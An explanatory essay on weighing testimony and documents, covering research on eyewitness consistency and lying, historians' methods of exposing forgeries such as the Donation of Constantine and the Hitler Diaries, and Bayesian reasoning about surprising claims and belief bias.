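Gilbert and Fisher (2006) showed people short videos of mock crimes and interviewed them twice. At the second interview, 98% of them added at least two details. On average, a witness repeated 20.4 details, dropped 9.2 and added 8.4. The repeated details were 95% accurate, the dropped ones 93% and the new ones 87%. A lawyer who persuaded a jury to ignore every new detail would therefore remove about seven true details for every false one, and the accuracy of the testimony left from the second interview would rise only from 93% to 95%.

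Contradictory details were 49% accurate, averaged over both versions. The maximum is 50%, since conflicting versions can't both be true, so 49% means that one of the two was nearly always right. If Anna says that the jacket was blue and later that it was black, it was quite likely one of the two, though her statements alone don't show which. In the wallet experiment, the second version was right only 40% of the time, so witnesses weren't changing their answers only to correct mistakes.

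The gap in accuracy between new and repeated details varies across experiments. In an experiment by Oeberst (2012), witnesses described a filmed altercation immediately and again a week later, and the details they added the second time were as accurate as the ones they repeated or dropped. A separate group estimated that 19% of the new details were correct, but 84% were. Krix and colleagues found that new details were about six percentage points less accurate than repeated ones. Odinot and colleagues (2013) found a larger gap in *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, where repeated details were 88% accurate and both new and dropped details were about 70% accurate.

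Some of this disagreement may come from how researchers score the statements. If a witness says "trousers" the first time and "jeans" the second, one researcher could count a repetition and another a new detail. Timing is also a problem, because witnesses give the dropped details in an earlier statement and the new ones in a later statement, when they have had more time to forget.

Two experiments at the University of Illinois avoided both problems by using lists of objects. In the first, 77 students saw 60 pictures, and in the second, 150 students looked at 40 objects on a table. The students then took two or three tests, typing the names of everything they could remember. The researchers timed the tests so that one group took its second test after the same delay as another group took its first. Repeated items were again the most accurate, and new and dropped items did not differ significantly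 in accuracy, although the timed comparison could have missed a modest difference. If the same is true of real witnesses, lawyers have no good reason to be more suspicious of a detail that first comes up in court than of one the witness has since left out.

### Why honest accounts change

What people remember depends partly on cues, such as questions, places and moods. A cue works best if it overlaps with what the person noticed at the time. Suppose Anna noticed the robber's limp because he stumbled at the kerb. If the patrol officer asks only about his face and clothes, she may not think of the limp. If the detective later asks her to sketch the street, drawing the kerb may remind her of it. But nothing in the sketch reminds her of the rucksack she mentioned earlier, so she leaves it out. Her two statements then differ, even though she hasn't changed her mind about either detail.

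This would also explain why repeated details are the most accurate, because they have come back in response to different cues.

A poor first interview can make a good witness look inconsistent later. About half of the students in the wallet experiment gave their first statement using a booklet with prompts and instructions to picture the scene again and draw a sketch. The others wrote down everything they could remember. A week later, everyone used the booklet. New details made up 19% of the second statement for students who had used the booklet both times, and 36% for the others, probably because the others had reported less at first (106 details on average instead of 131) and so had more left to add.

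Witnesses also change how sure they need to be before they mention something. If the detective tells Anna that anything might help, she may offer a guess she would leave out under oath.

Similar events are especially easy to confuse. *Repeated recall of repeated events* re-analyses five studies in which people described one of several similar experiences. They often assigned details to the wrong occasion and changed parts of their reports from one telling to the next. A tenant who has had the same argument with his landlord on six evenings may honestly misremember on which evening a cup was broken.

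### What a contradiction shows about the rest

In their second study, Brewer and colleagues showed witnesses a filmed robbery and interviewed them twice, two weeks apart. No single measure of consistency explained more than 10% of the variation in the witnesses' overall accuracy. Accuracy about one aspect of the robbery, such as the robber's appearance, also didn't predict accuracy about others, such as what the bystanders did. If people remember the parts of an event more or less separately, a witness's mistake about the robber's jacket is little evidence that they are wrong about the gun.

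Helm and Chen (2025), in *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, report the current view that inconsistencies reveal "little or nothing" about testimony beyond the inconsistent statement itself. This goes slightly too far for contradictions. In the wallet experiment, the number of new details was unrelated to a witness's accuracy (a correlation of −0.03), but the number of contradictions had a correlation of −0.50 with accuracy. Some of that correlation is automatic, because contradictory details are often wrong and count towards the witness's overall accuracy. The correlation between contradictions and the accuracy of the rest of the testimony was −0.32.

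The Illinois students who dropped and added more items were also less accurate about the items they repeated. The correlation was −0.55, or −0.25 without the most extreme students. The researchers suggest that some people are more willing to report things they are unsure of. These guesses are often wrong and tend to appear on one test but not another.

A correlation of −0.32 may correspond to only a small difference in accuracy, though. The standard deviation of overall accuracy in the wallet experiment was about five percentage points. If accuracy on the rest of the statement varied about as much, a witness whose number of contradictions was one standard deviation above average would be only about 1.5 points less accurate on the rest. Real witnesses differ more from one another than students who all watched the same film in a classroom, so contradictions may predict accuracy better in court,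 but we can't tell from these experiments how much better.

A more direct way to test a witness's memory is to ask about an event whose details are known. In *Can within-individual consistency in episodic recall be used to retrospectively estimate eyewitness memory?*, Tsao and Tseng (2025) showed people a film of a burglary and, a week later, a film of a different one. People who remembered the first more accurately tended to remember the second more accurately too, mainly in its central details. The correlation was stronger when the two films were very similar.

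### Witnesses who differ and witnesses who talk

Two honest witnesses can give quite different accounts without contradicting each other. *Consistency amongst pairs* describes an experiment in which pairs of children took part in a science lesson and then answered questions separately on two occasions. Between 32% and 55% of the details came from only one child in a pair. Clarke reports in *U.K. Study of Consistency Among Pairs of Child Witnesses Shows Surprising Results* that there were 58 pairs, aged five to nine. An adult led them in breaking the lesson's rules, for example by opening a box with a "top secret" experiment inside, and asked them not to tell. According to Clarke, all the details that only one child mentioned were accurate.

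The researchers scored each pair by overlap, as the Glass-Olsson measure does, but used counts of details instead of probabilities. If each child gives 20 details and they have 10 in common, their score is 10/30, or 33%, even if all 30 details are true. Earlier studies found about 66% consistency, but they used narrower questions. Children who hear "What rides did you go on?" will give more similar answers than children who hear "What happened at the fair?" A low score can therefore result simply from the interviewer letting the children choose what to talk about.

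When witnesses talk to each other, their accounts become more alike, but mistakes can also spread between them. Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003) showed the two members of each pair different films of the same event, so that each saw things the other couldn't. Of the witnesses who then discussed the event, 71% later reported something they had learned only from the discussion. People often forget where they learned something, so a witness can believe she saw what another witness told her.

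The detectives' suspicion of new details makes more sense when witnesses have talked to each other. Krix and colleagues told their students not to discuss the film, so the 86% accuracy of new details doesn't apply to a witness who has spent an hour with the others in a waiting room. And if Ben heard about the limp from Anna, his report of it adds no evidence to hers.

Talking to each other can also help witnesses. In laboratory experiments, witnesses interviewed together have corrected each other's mistakes and recalled new information. But only accounts given before they talk can count as independent, so an interviewer who also wants independent accounts should question them separately first, as Dutch investigators did in a field study of serious incidents such as police shootings.

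### Why liars can be consistent

All these witnesses were trying to tell the truth. Most legal professionals also expect liars to be less consistent than truth-tellers. In a survey by Strömwall and Granhag, 82% of police officers, 72% of prosecutors and 74% of judges said truth-tellers are more consistent.

*What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, a preprint, combines 257 results from 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. Its effect size, g, is the difference between the average truth-teller and the average liar, measured in standard deviations. The last column of the table converts g into the chance that a randomly chosen truth-teller is more consistent than a randomly chosen liar. (The conversion assumes that both groups follow bell curves with the same spread.)

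| What the interviewer compares | g | Chance that the truth-teller is more consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of one statement | 0.22 | 56% |
| Several statements by one person | 0.05 | 51% |
| Statements by people telling the same story | 0.39 | 61% |
| A statement with outside evidence | 1.38 | 84% |

Comparing a person's statements with one another distinguishes liars from truth-tellers only slightly better than chance. The estimate for groups is too uncertain to show whether liars and truth-tellers differ at all. Checking statements against outside evidence works much better, especially if the interviewer reveals the evidence late or gradually, because a liar who already knows about a shop's security camera can make his story fit the recording.

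In 1999, Granhag and Strömwall proposed the "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis to explain why liars are consistent. They suggested that liars try to remember what they said last time and repeat it, while truth-tellers try to remember the event again, so they lose some details and find others. Liars also prepare more. Cahill, Fisher and Rivard gave people a book of cartoons to look at while they waited for an interview, and those who were about to lie looked at fewer cartoons.

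*The devil is in the detail* (Hudson, Vrij and colleagues) tested the hypothesis with 160 people. Truth-tellers watched a nature documentary. Liars stole a USB stick as part of the experiment, read a summary of the documentary and claimed to have been watching it. Everyone described the documentary twice, with a three-minute break. Contrary to the hypothesis, liars didn't repeat significantly more details or drop significantly fewer. But truth-tellers did add more new ones. A new detail may therefore be slight evidence that a witness is honest, even though it is a little less likely to be correct than a repeated one.

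Liars find it harder to be consistent when they can't prepare for the question. In a 2009 experiment by Vrij and colleagues, pairs of people either had lunch at a restaurant or only pretended to have been there. When the interviewer asked where the closest diners had been sitting, the liars often contradicted each other. Leins, Fisher and Vrij (2012) asked people twice about the objects in a room, such as whether some shoes were to the left or right of a radio. Some people answered in words or drew a sketch both times, and others switched between the two. Truth-tellers were highly consistent either way, but liars were much less consistent when they had to switch.

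Hudson and colleagues also gave some people a new interviewer and asked some to tell the story backwards, but neither change did much to make liars inconsistent.

### A procedure for comparing two statements

Suppose a detective has two statements from Anna. Before comparing them, she should find out what the interviewers asked, preferably from a recording, because a difference between the answers may only reflect a difference between the questions. She should also ask whom Anna has talked to and what she has read about the robbery. She can then sort the differences:

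| First statement | Second statement | Belief in the detail | Belief in Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| He had a rucksack | Rucksack not mentioned | Lower it slightly | No change |
| Limp not mentioned | He had a limp | Lower it slightly, or a lot if she may have heard it from someone | No change |
| Blue jacket | Black jacket | Don't rely on either colour | Lower it slightly, and more if there are many contradictions |
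| He wore trousers | He wore jeans | No change | No change |
| He ran away on foot | He ran away on foot, but a camera shows him getting into a car | Reject it if the recording is reliable | Lower it, especially if she has a reason to lie |

"Slightly" here is relative to a detail Anna gave both times. A limp she mentioned only once is still probably real if her memory is otherwise good and nobody suggested it to her.

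The detective should also ask Anna why her description of the jacket's colour changed. CREST's *When does inconsistency matter*, a guide from a British security research centre, points out that a witness may have a plausible explanation. Perhaps Anna first saw the robber under a street lamp and then in the light of a shop window. She could have invented that explanation, but the detective can visit the street after dark to check the lighting.

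## Checking a document: external and internal criticism

A detective can ask Anna why she changed the colour of the robber's jacket, but a historian can't ask a dead emperor about his charter, and the emperor may not have written it. Historians therefore first check whether a document is what it appears to be (external criticism), then work out what it means and whether its author was able and willing to tell the truth (internal criticism). The French historians Langlois and Seignobos set out both procedures in *Introduction to the Study of History* (1904) for students who, they thought, would otherwise tend to believe whatever they read.

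### The questions in order

External criticism comes first, since nobody needs to know whether Constantine was honest in a letter he didn't write. It has four questions:

1. Is this the text that the author wrote? Most ancient documents survive only as copies of copies, and every copyist makes mistakes.
2. Who wrote it, where and when? The historian examines the handwriting, the language, the set phrases that officials used at the time, and the latest events the author knew about. She also looks for mentions of the document elsewhere. If nobody mentioned an early medieval charter until the seventeenth century, it may be a modern forgery.
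3. Did anyone add to it later?
4. Where did the author get his information?

Internal criticism has four more:

5. What did the author mean by these words, in his own time and place?
6. Did he have a reason to lie? He may have wanted to gain something, to flatter himself or his party, to avoid shocking his readers or to tell a better story.
7. Could he have known? It matters where he was, what he was paying attention to and how long he waited before writing.
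8. If he heard it from someone else, who saw it, and did the account reach him in writing or by word of mouth?

Modern historians also ask about the document's material and its provenance, the record of where it was found and who has owned it since. Both belong with the second question, and so does checking the vocabulary. Although that involves reading the text closely, its purpose is to find out who wrote the text and when.

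A genuine document can still be full of falsehoods. Langlois and Seignobos point out that a signature on the minutes of a meeting shows that the signatory agreed to them, but not that he attended. They want the historian to assess the writer's honesty and knowledge separately for each statement, so the date, the price and the buyer's name in a single contract of sale each need their own check. They also distrust vivid detail and an air of sincerity, since a practised liar can supply both. Even a statement that passes these checks is only probable, and the historian needs independent documents to confirm it.

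### Counting copies once

If three chroniclers record the same event, and two of them copied the third, the historian has only one independent report. Langlois and Seignobos apply the same rule to manuscripts. Suppose 18 copies of a text contain one version of a sentence and two contain another. If 17 of the 18 were copied from the remaining one, their greater number is no evidence that their version is correct.

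Historians look for shared mistakes to find out who copied whom. Two people who describe a battle correctly may both have seen it, but they would seldom make the same mistake independently. Examiners catch cheats the same way, when two candidates who sat together give the same wrong answers. A historian can often use these errors to draw up a family tree of the surviving copies and discard those that descend from another copy she already has.

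Langlois and Seignobos hold that agreement between two reports doesn't establish anything until someone has shown that the reports are independent. They also think that two accounts that differ in most respects but agree on a few points are better evidence for those points than two accounts that match throughout. Honest observers notice different things, so a complete match suggests a common source.

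### The Donation of Constantine

In the Donation of Constantine, the Roman emperor describes how Pope Sylvester converted him to Christianity and cured his leprosy. In return he makes Sylvester head of all the other patriarchs and gives him vast regions of the empire. UMBC's *On the Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine* dates the text to the eighth century, roughly 400 years after Constantine's death. The leprosy story came from a popular legend about Sylvester, so medieval readers who compared the Donation with the legend would have found that they agreed.

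According to HistoryLab's *Discourse on the forgery of the alleged donation of Constantine*, the churchman Nicholas of Cusa was one of the first to notice that the Donation did not fit other documents. The Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla made the fraud public in about 1440. Christopher Coleman's English edition, *The Treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (1922), contains arguments based on the wording of the text and on outside records.

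Valla found several anachronisms in the wording. Constantine mentions his "satraps", who were Persian governors and would not appear in a Roman decree. He sets the pope above the patriarch of Constantinople only days after his conversion, when the site was still the town of Byzantium. Later in the document he announces that he will build a city there. He gives Sylvester a diadem of gold and jewels, though Valla believed that a diadem was a band of cloth. The Latin is also far too clumsy to be the work of an emperor's secretaries.

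Valla also looked for the traces that such a gift should have left elsewhere. The Roman historian Eutropius, who lived in the same century as Constantine, wrote that the empire passed to Constantine's sons. Many of the emperors' coins survived, but Valla knew of none that a pope had issued as ruler of Rome. According to other Christian writings, Constantine was a believer before Sylvester became pope, which contradicts the story that Sylvester converted him as pope. Valla added that Gratian, who compiled the standard medieval collection of church law, had not included the Donation, and that somebody else had inserted it.

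Even the objection to the satraps depends on outside records, because Valla had to know how Roman officials wrote. The forger knew the legend of Sylvester but apparently had little sense of the official Latin of the fourth century. Valla had read a great deal of ancient Latin, so he could compare the Donation with writings that its author hadn't imitated. His long argument that no emperor would give away half his empire is weaker, since rulers sometimes act foolishly.

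Valla had a motive to attack the Donation, because he worked for King Alfonso of Aragon, who was in conflict with the pope. His motive doesn't matter here, because readers could look up the satraps for themselves rather than take his word.

### The Hitler Diaries

In April 1983 the German magazine *Stern* announced that one of its reporters, Gerd Heidemann, had found sixty volumes of Hitler's diaries. The forger Konrad Kujau had written them. The archivist Josef Henke describes in *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries* how the German Federal Archives examined them.

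Experts had approved the handwriting a year earlier. *Stern* had shown Henke some loose papers from the same collection without mentioning any diaries, and three originals and a copy went to a police laboratory with genuine samples from the archives. The police, an American expert and a Swiss expert all concluded that the writing seemed to be Hitler's. But DW's *How a German magazine fell for fake Hitler diaries* reports that Kujau had also written some of the samples the experts used for comparison. A match with one of those samples showed only that the same man had written both. The police also had genuine samples, so the forged ones don't fully explain the mistake. Kujau was very good at imitating Hitler's handwriting, and Henke says the result seemed to be a masterpiece.

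Kujau was much worse at history. Henke and a colleague, Klaus Oldenhage, studied three volumes separately so that neither could influence the other. They found almost nothing that a newspaper reader of the time wouldn't have known. The volumes left out secret decisions that historians later discovered in the archives. They also contained plain errors. In an entry for 9 January 1934, Hitler tries to stop President Hindenburg from sparing the Dutchman condemned for burning down the Reichstag, but Hindenburg had already refused mercy on 6 January. An entry for June 1934 gives the minister of justice a title that did not come into official use until October.

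Some officials at the interior ministry still had doubts, so the archivists asked for four more volumes. In these they recognized Kujau's sources, the Nazi party newspaper and Max Domarus's detailed postwar collection of Hitler's speeches and proclamations. The diaries covered the same events that Domarus selected, often in the same words, and repeated many of his mistakes. Kujau also misread Domarus. In 1937 Hitler sent General von Epp a telegram congratulating him on the fiftieth anniversary of his joining the army. In the diary, von Epp congratulates Hitler on that anniversary, although Hitler was only 48.

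Before the archivists found this out, a historian could have checked the diaries against Domarus and been impressed by how well they agreed.

The chemical evidence didn't depend on anyone's knowledge of German history. In March 1983, a month before *Stern*'s announcement, a government chemist warned that one of the loose sheets might contain a whitener unknown in Hitler's lifetime, and he wanted a second opinion. *Stern* published before he had finished. *The Pursuit of Fakery* reports that when government laboratories tested the diaries themselves, the first hint of forgery was that the paper glowed under ultraviolet light. This glow is typical of optical brighteners, which manufacturers have used in paper since the mid-1950s, but the volumes were dated 1934, 1941 and 1943. Chemical separation confirmed that the paper contained brighteners. According to Time's *Hitler's Forged Diaries*,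 government chemists also analysed the covers, bindings, labels and glue. The Federal Archives declared the diaries a forgery on 6 May, two weeks after *Stern* announced them.

Henke thinks any historian of the period could have exposed the diaries from their contents, and he is probably right. But the paper dated from the 1950s, which proved the forgery without a long argument about whether Hitler would have written something so dull.

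### The Gospel of Jesus' Wife

Laboratory tests of the material did not expose the next forgery. In September 2012 Karen King, a historian at Harvard, presented a small piece of papyrus with a few broken lines in Coptic, the language of Christian Egypt. In one of them Jesus speaks of "my wife". Tests published in 2014 dated the papyrus to roughly the eighth century and found that the ink resembled ancient ink. The text also sounded like early Christian writing, since most of its phrases had close parallels in the Gospel of Thomas, an ancient collection of sayings attributed to Jesus.

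A modern forger could have arranged all of this. Blank scraps of ancient papyrus are for sale, and a forger can make convincing ink from soot. The phrases sounded ancient because they appear in an ancient text, the Gospel of Thomas. In a guest post on the NT Blog (2015), the independent scholar Andrew Bernhard showed that every line of the fragment contains one or more snippets found close together in that gospel. The words for "Mary" and "my wife" looked like insertions, and a few pronouns seemed to have changed from masculine to feminine.

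An ancient author could also have borrowed from the Gospel of Thomas, so these parallels alone don't show that the fragment is modern. Stronger evidence comes from an error in Michael Grondin's online edition of the gospel, which has an English translation under each Coptic word. In the November 2002 PDF, he accidentally left out a one-letter marker that belongs before the word for "life". The same marker is missing before the same word in the first line of the papyrus. The Bart Ehrman Blog's *Back to the Forgery of the Gospel of Jesus' Wife* notes that this line also breaks off mid-word, exactly where a line ends in the surviving manuscript of Thomas.

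An ancient scribe might have dropped the letter by chance. But Bernhard (2017), in *Postscript*, found more evidence in an English translation that the papyrus's owner had given to King. The translation shares several peculiarities with Grondin's English and appears to translate two Coptic words that are not on the papyrus. One of them, a word for "for", occurs in the matching passage of Thomas, but a translator working from the papyrus would have had no reason to include it. The owner gave King the translation in 2011, long after Grondin had started his edition, so Grondin couldn't have copied from it. Bernhard concluded that somebody composed the fragment after November 2002, though he did not try to prove who.

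The provenance lost its credibility in 2016, when the journalist Ariel Sabar traced the papyrus to Walter Fritz, a man living in Florida. As Bernhard summarizes Sabar's reporting, Fritz first denied owning it, then said it belonged to a friend, and finally admitted that it was his. He also denied having studied Egyptology in Berlin until Sabar verified that he had, and an honest witness wouldn't forget what he studied at university. These contradictions made his account of where the papyrus came from unreliable, though they don't prove that he forged the text. After Sabar's article, King said that the evidence now pointed towards forgery.

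### What agreement with the record is worth

Kujau worked from a book that historians would naturally use to check him, and the Gospel of Jesus' Wife borrows phrases from a text that every expert in the field would compare with it. Both forgeries were therefore bound to agree with the record to some extent. Such agreement is weaker evidence of authenticity when more forgers have access to the record.

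Suppose a historian thinks a diary is 50% likely to be genuine and compares ten of its entries with a published chronicle. Suppose also that a genuine diary would agree with the chronicle 90% of the time. If forgers had to work from memory and agreed with it only 5% of the time, agreement would raise the probability that the diary is genuine to 95%. But if four out of five forgers owned the chronicle and agreed with it 95% of the time, while the rest worked from memory, 77% of forged diaries would agree with it, and agreement would raise the probability only to 54%. If every forger owned the chronicle, agreement would count slightly against the diary.

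Now suppose that one of the ten entries repeats a mistake in the chronicle. A real diarist would have had a 1% chance of making the same mistake, and a forger copying the chronicle would have had a 50% chance of repeating it. The probability that the diary is genuine then falls from 54% to about 2%. This one shared mistake is much stronger evidence than the diary's agreement with the chronicle's correct statements, which had barely changed the probability.

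So a historian should ask whether a forger could have arranged each test's result. The answer depends on the forger as well as the test. Old material is weak evidence that a papyrus text is genuine, because old papyrus is for sale. But modern material was decisive against Kujau, who hadn't thought about whiteners. Langlois and Seignobos already had a version of this rule. They held that a document proves itself genuine when it mentions facts we know from other sources that a forger could not have had.

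### A genuine book that fitted badly

The Grolier Codex would have failed a test of agreement with the record. This painted Maya book about the planet Venus went on show at the Grolier Club in New York in 1971, and scholars soon wrote papers disputing its authenticity. According to Yale Scientific, their main objections were that it had more pictures and fewer hieroglyphs than the three Maya books already known, and that its origins were dubious because looters had found it. Eric Thompson, a leading British expert on the Maya, thought that someone had painted it in modern times on old paper, according to The Conversation's *Grolier Codex ruled genuine*.

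But three books are a very small sample. If you know nothing about how common a style is, and all three books you have seen share it, a standard rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace gives a one-in-five chance that the next book will be different. A genuine Maya book could therefore easily look odd, while a forger had every reason to imitate the three books that experts would compare with his. So the codex's strange appearance was poor evidence against it. The wrong title for a minister was good evidence against the Hitler Diaries because historians have thousands of records of what German ministers called themselves in 1934.

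In *The Fourth Maya Codex*, Coe, Houston and colleagues reviewed all the known research on the codex in 2016 and concluded that it was genuine. Radiocarbon tests had dated the paper to the thirteenth century, but sceptics had already replied that a forger could have found ancient paper, as Live Science's *Disputed Maya Codex Is Authentic, Scholars Say* notes. The stronger evidence was that the codex contained details nobody knew in 1964, when a Mexican collector bought it and any forger must already have finished. According to Latina Lista's *Maya Grolier Codex is the real thing*, a forger would have had to paint gods that archaeologists had not yet discovered and make the pigment Maya blue, which no laboratory synthesized until the 1980s. One picture shows a mountain god with a flaring, split headdress. Other images of the god first turned up at Maya sites several decades later, according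 to Science News' *Ancient Maya codex not fake, new analysis claims*.

Mexico's national institute of anthropology and history ran its own tests and declared the book authentic in 2018. Mexico News Daily reports that the institute dated it to between 1021 and 1154, somewhat earlier than the first radiocarbon results. The institute attributed the plain style that had made experts suspicious to the book's age, since it is older than the other three.

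Langlois and Seignobos warned that too much suspicion is almost as harmful as too much trust, and gave examples of genuine medieval writings that overeager critics had declared false. The codex's critics could have noted in 1971 which of its features had no known parallel and waited to see whether archaeologists found parallels later. That test would not work for a similar book that surfaced today, because photographs of the mountain god's headdress are now in print and a forger could copy it.

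## Comparing a claim with what one already believes

The first critics of the Grolier Codex doubted it because it looked unlike the Maya books they knew. People judge most of what they hear in a similar way. If a stranger at a party tells you that large colonies of wild boar live on the southern tip of Greenland, you have no second witness or document to consult, but you can still compare the claim with what you believe about boar and Greenland. Bovens and Hartmann, who use this example, give a formula for how far to believe such a claim.

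### The formula for a single claim

Let c be the probability of the claim on your background beliefs, before anyone reports it. For a single claim, Bovens and Hartmann treat this number as its coherence with what you already believe. Let r be the source's reliability, defined as before, so that a likelihood ratio of 10 means a reliability of 0.9. Bayes' theorem then gives:

P(claim | report) = 1 / ((1 − r)/c + r)

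Suppose the stranger's reliability is 0.9, and you think it 80% likely that farmers keep sheep in southern Greenland but only 1% likely that wild boar live there. If he says farmers keep sheep there, you should be 98% confident that they do. If he says wild boar live there, you should be only 9% confident. His report about the boar would need a likelihood ratio of 99 to make you 50% confident.

The discount is right because a source has many more chances to be wrong about improbable things. Suppose the stranger would assert half of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 claims like the one about the boar, 10 are true, so he would assert 5 truths and about 50 falsehoods. Out of 1,000 claims like the one about the sheep, 800 are true, so he would assert 400 truths and 10 falsehoods. If a source is equally reliable about both claims, but not perfectly reliable, the claim that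 fits better with what one already believes is always more probable after the report. The reversals that make it impossible to rank sets of claims therefore can't happen here.

But c is only the hearer's opinion. If she knows little about Greenland, her surprise is weak evidence about what lives there.

### What a hearer loses by rejecting surprises

Suppose a gardener asks a botanist whether each of 1,000 plants is native to the area. The botanist is right 95% of the time, the gardener's guesses are right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The gardener accepts only the answers that match her guesses.

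| | Gardener right | Gardener wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Botanist right | 665 | 285 |
| Botanist wrong | 35 | 15 |

Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question agree, so the 680 answers she accepts include 15 on which she and the botanist are both wrong. The other 665, about 98%, are true, compared with 95% if she had accepted everything. But 285 of the 320 answers she rejects, or 89%, are also true. She has rejected 30% of the botanist's true answers, about eight for every mistake she avoided.

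If she keeps her own opinion wherever they disagree, she is still right about 700 plants. She now knows which of her opinions are more likely to be right, but she hasn't corrected any of them.

The formula doesn't support this policy. When the two disagree, the gardener would give the botanist's answer a probability of 30% based on her own guess alone. The botanist's likelihood ratio is 95/5, or 19, which raises that probability to 89%. The gardener should be a little less confident than usual in the botanist's surprising answers, but she should still believe them. Rejecting them makes sense only if holding a false belief would be more than about eight times worse for her than going without a true one.

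Shared errors make the policy worse. If the botanist and the gardener learned from the same field guide, she might make all 50 of his mistakes too. She would then accept 750 answers, only 93% of them true, and every answer she rejected would be correct.

### The sun on the right and the hard water

The Greek historian Herodotus reports in his *Histories* (4.42) that the Egyptian king Necho sent a Phoenician crew south from the Red Sea, and that they sailed round Africa and returned through the Strait of Gibraltar in the third year. Herodotus accepted the voyage but disbelieved one detail, that the sailors had the sun on their right as they went round. But a ship passing the southern end of Africa on this route heads west, and south of the tropics the midday sun is in the north, so it would have been on their right.

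Herodotus wrote that he had travelled up the Nile as far as Elephantine, near modern Aswan. A short way further south, the midday sun is in the north for part of the year. This never happens in any of the places he had been, so he couldn't know from experience what sailors would see beyond them. The story was more than a century old, so he had good reason to hesitate over it, but he had less reason to reject it because he already believed that the crew had been to places he had not.

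The best-known argument that the voyage took place now rests on the detail he disbelieved. Someone inventing a voyage would hardly add something no Greek would believe. The detail is good evidence that somebody had gone south of the tropic, but it doesn't prove that anyone rounded Africa, because sailors in the southern Red Sea also see the midday sun in the north every summer.

John Locke tells a similar story in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). A Dutch ambassador told the king of Siam that water in Holland sometimes became so hard in cold weather that men walked on it, and that it would hold up an elephant. The king replied that he had believed the ambassador's strange stories so far because the ambassador seemed sober and fair, "but now I am sure you lie".

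In the essay on miracles in his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume says that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost was right to require very strong testimony. But Hume adds in a note that no Indian could have seen water fail to freeze in a cold country. The prince would have seen only liquid water at home whether or not water froze in cold countries, so this experience has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence against the reports.

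That leaves only a general expectation that things behave abroad as they do at home. It justifies asking for more than one traveller's word, which is all Hume claims for the prince, but it doesn't justify the king's certainty. Hume also thought analogy counted against reports of ice, because water shows no sign of hardening until it suddenly freezes. But coconut oil sets on a cool morning, so a king in Siam could have known of a liquid that turns solid in mild cold.

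### When a claim lowers trust in its source

The king of Siam also changed his mind about the ambassador. A simple model shows when he should. Suppose that a reliable ambassador always answers yes-or-no questions correctly and an unreliable one answers at random. The king asks whether people can walk on water in Holland, and the ambassador says yes. A reliable man would say this with probability c, the king's own probability that it's true, and an unreliable one with probability one half. So:

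odds that he is reliable, after = odds before × c / 0.5

If the king was 95% sure the ambassador was reliable and thought his claim about ice was 1% likely to be true, his trust should fall to 28%. A claim he thought 90% likely would have raised it to 97%. For the same reason, we are right to lose trust in a man who says he saw the sun rise in the west. But the update is only as good as the hearer's initial estimate of how likely the claim is, so a hearer who is badly wrong about a subject will lose trust in the people who could correct him.

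Suppose the ambassador gives four surprising answers, all true. The king initially gives each a 10% chance and treats them as unrelated. His trust in the ambassador falls from 95% to 79% after the first answer, then to 43%, 13% and 3%. Hearing three more true answers lowers his confidence in the first from 81% to 13%, and he gives each of the others a 13% chance too.

The king mistakenly treated the answers as unrelated. People skate in Holland, sledges cross the rivers, and boats get stuck in harbour, all because Dutch winters are cold enough to harden water. Suppose the king gives this one fact a 10% chance and sees that the four answers are all true if it is true and all false if it is false. A reliable ambassador would then give all four with a probability of 10%, and one answering at random with a probability of 1 in 16. The king's trust should rise to 97%, and so should his belief in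 the ice. The calculation changes if an unreliable ambassador keeps his story consistent. If he tossed a single coin and made his other answers match, four answers would be no more evidence than one, and the king's trust would be 79%.

The king can also ask about things he can check. In this model, each correct answer doubles the odds that the ambassador is reliable. If the probability that he is reliable starts at 3%, it takes six correct answers to raise it above 50%.

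### Scientists and unwelcome results

Scientists also judge a study partly by whether they agree with its conclusion. *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) describes two tests of this. In the first, Koehler gave advanced graduate students weak or strong beliefs about fictitious issues and then asked them to judge research reports. They rated reports that agreed with these beliefs as better research, especially when the beliefs were strong.

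The second test used a real dispute. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), Koehler sent materials to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, and 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied. Each respondent judged an invented telepathy experiment. Some versions had careful randomization and judges who didn't know the right answers, and others were sloppy. Some versions found evidence of telepathy and others didn't. Both groups gave higher ratings to experiments whose results agreed with their beliefs. The effect was somewhat larger among the sceptics, but the difference was only marginally significant.

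Koehler thought that a Bayesian might be able to defend this behaviour. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of careful-looking experiments have a hidden flaw, and that flawed experiments give a positive result half the time, whether or not telepathy exists. Sound ones give a positive result 80% of the time if telepathy exists and 5% of the time if it doesn't. After a positive result, a sceptic who gave telepathy a 1% chance should put the chance of a hidden flaw at 49%, while a believer who gave it a 90% chance should put it at only 7%. Both are reasoning correctly from their starting beliefs. But this defence covers only flaws that the reader can't see. If a report describes how the experimenters chose the judges, its conclusion has no bearing on whether they chose them well.

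People also read unwelcome results more closely. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes a 1977 experiment in which Mahoney sent psychologists versions of a manuscript with the same method but different results. The manuscript accidentally contained a technically relevant misprint, and reviewers who disliked the results were significantly more likely to notice it.

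The objections can also be poor. Kaplan (2009), in *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students' Reasoning*, interviewed ten students who had taken a statistics course. None spontaneously discussed the design of two medical studies, but they looked for flaws in an experiment on extrasensory perception. One wanted the participants to choose among 30 pictures instead of four. Kaplan calculated that 28 correct guesses out of 450 would then have been equally significant, but a 6% success rate would hardly have convinced the student.

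A more serious mistake is to use a prior belief twice. In a 1979 experiment that MacCoun also describes, Lord and colleagues showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two fictitious studies, one finding that it deters murder and one failing to find this. Both groups became more extreme in their views. Suppose a supporter is 80% sure of deterrence, trusts both designs equally before seeing the results, and should give each study a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of its own finding. The two studies then cancel, and she should remain 80% sure. If she cuts the unwelcome study's ratio to 1.5 because she doubts its conclusion, she counts her prior belief twice and ends up 89% sure. Bayes' theorem allows her to infer that the unwelcome study is probably the flawed one, but that inference should not make her more confident of deterrence.

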